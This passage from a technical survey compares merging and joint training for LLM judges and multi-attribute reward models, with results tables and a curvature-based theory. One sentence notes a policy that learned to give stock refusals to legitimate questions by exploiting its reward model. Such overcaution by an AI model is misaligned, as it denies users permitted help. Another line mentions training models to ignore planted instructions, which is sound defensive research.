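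Joint training lowered the average for direct assessment at both sizes but barely changed the average for pairwise ranking. With the larger backbone, the whole loss comes from MT Bench, where the correlation fell by 0.104. MT Bench has only 320 responses, so the fall is about two standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. The average loss was 0.030 with the larger backbone and 0.054 with the 7B model, but size may not be the reason, because Kim and colleagues trained the larger model with LoRA adapters and list none for the 7B model.

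Merging gave the best average in every case, though not the best score on every benchmark. At 7B, it scored 5.4 points below joint training on HHH, which has 221 pairs. The 7B merged model's FLASK score of 0.659 also looks wrong, because it is identical to the larger model's and is listed as 0.617 in the paper's main results. Using 0.617, the 7B merged model's average is 0.610, still well above the others.

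Kim and colleagues tried six ways of merging and chose the one that did best on these benchmarks, an advantage joint training didn't have. That selection can't explain the whole result, because all six beat the joint 7B model on MT Bench and four beat it on Vicuna Bench. Merging two models trained on the same format with different random seeds gave slightly worse results than not merging, so the benefit came from combining the formats.

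### When merging does better than joint training

Later results are mixed on whether merging is the better choice. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained 8B evaluators on translations of the same examples into six languages. The joint model scored below the separate models in every language, and merging recovered most of the loss. Conflict between the languages seems unlikely to have caused the loss, because a model trained only on Hindi scored 0.76 on German, compared with 0.75 for the German model and 0.70 for the joint one. The joint model may have needed different training settings.

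Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, using an 8B judge that decides whether a response meets a criterion. For each training response, they generated a second one intended to get the opposite verdict, then trained the judge jointly on single responses and pairs. This beat merging on all six criteria, even though they chose the best merging weight for each criterion. As in *Prometheus 2*, the joint training combined rating formats. Each criterion had its own LoRA adapter, so the criteria couldn't interfere with one another.

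In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P merged versions of a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. Each version was trained on extra examples for one skill, such as ignoring instructions planted in the text. Averaging four of them kept about half of the gains. Adding their full weight changes kept less and lowered general accuracy by 9 points. Two models trained jointly on all the examples gained more on these skills than the specialised versions did.

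| Experiment | What the training combines | Measure | Separate | Joint | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 7B | Rating formats | Correlation, direct assessment | 0.539 | 0.485 | 0.624 |
| Doddapaneni and colleagues, 8B | Languages | Weighted kappa | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Zangooei and colleagues, 8B | Rating formats | Macro-F1 (mean F1 over both verdicts) | 87.9 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
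| Khan and colleagues, 0.4B | Kinds of training example | Share of skill gains kept | 100% | 116–120% | 52–64% |

Merging did better than joint training where joint training had caused a loss, but worse where it had helped. Merging is therefore a possible remedy for negative transfer, but a poor default until someone has measured whether joint training causes a loss.

Zangooei and colleagues offer a theory of when the two methods should differ. Near the starting weights, they approximate each loss by a quadratic with its own minimum $\theta_k^*$ and curvature matrix $H_k$. For two equally weighted losses, joint training then reaches

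$$\theta_{\text{joint}}=(H_1+H_2)^{-1}(H_1\theta_1^*+H_2\theta_2^*).$$

If the two losses have equal curvature, joint training reaches the plain average of their minima, as merging does. If the curvatures differ, joint training sets each weight closer to the minimum of the loss that is more sensitive to that weight.

Suppose one attribute's loss is lowest at $(1,0)$ and has curvature 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The other's is lowest at $(0,1)$ and has the curvatures reversed. Joint training ends at about $(0.91,0.91)$, and merging ends at $(0.5,0.5)$. Each attribute's loss is 0.45 above its minimum after joint training and 1.375 above it after merging.

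Attribute ratings should usually be closer to this example than to the equal-curvature case. With the regression loss, the curvature of attribute $k$ on the shared weights is roughly $2\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top w_kw_k^\top J]$ near a good fit, so it depends on the attribute's head $w_k$. Correctness and helpfulness may have similar heads, but verbosity's is probably different. Averaging five models would then keep only about a fifth of the weight change needed to predict verbosity, unless the other four moved the same weights in the same direction.

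Merging can still do better on test data by averaging out errors that the separate models don't share. Zangooei and colleagues use this to explain the *Prometheus 2* result, and describe its two datasets as separately collected. But Kim and colleagues made their pairs from the same responses they used for direct assessment, which makes this explanation less convincing. If annotators misjudge several attributes of a response together, models trained on separate attributes will have even fewer independent errors to average out.

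Merging attribute models would also create a problem that these evaluators don't have, because each attribute head is trained on its own backbone's features and the merged backbone produces different ones. Refitting the heads with the merged backbone frozen would take little computation and couldn't cause new interference. The developer would still have to train all five single-attribute models first, so merging saves computation when scoring responses but not during training. Those five models would, however, provide everything needed to measure a joint model's transfer gap.

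### Training the overall score alongside the attributes

How the heads are trained also matters. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs for a 7B reward model that judges answers to questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the two attributes describe the same responses. It also set each attribute's weight for each question.

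The single design predicts only the weighted score. The sequential design learns the two attributes first, then freezes the trained weights and trains a small network to combine the two attribute scores into a weighted score. The parallel design trains heads for both attributes and the weighted score together. The table shows accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2 points.

| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
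|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Training the weighted score in parallel was associated with better accuracy on both attributes, as was SMORM's added preference head. But the parallel design's attribute heads also learned from the ratings of 7,853 preference pairs. According to Wen and colleagues, the first stage of sequential training used only the other 13,802 rated examples. The extra ratings could account for some of the improvement.

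The sequential design was also at a disadvantage on the weighted score because its final network receives the two attribute scores but not the question. It therefore has no basis for weighting helpfulness over harmlessness, or the reverse. If an answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, its correct weighted score could be either value, depending on the question. Giving that network the question too would make the comparison fairer.

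Neither design shows whether helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other, because both train the two attributes together, with no single-attribute model for comparison. Wen and colleagues support the parallel design with a proof that uses the same Fisher-information argument as SMORM's, so using it to rule out conflict is difficult for the same reason.

They also compared the language models trained with each reward model. On the safety benchmark BeaverTails-V, with the parallel design, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 62.7% of decided cases for helpfulness and 67.9% for harmlessness. The figures were 51.4% and 52.6% with the sequential design, and only 13.9% and 29.1% with the single design, because that language model had learned to give stock refusals even to legitimate questions. Such results depend on how the language model exploits a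 reward model's mistakes, so they can't replace measurements of the reward model's accuracy on each attribute.
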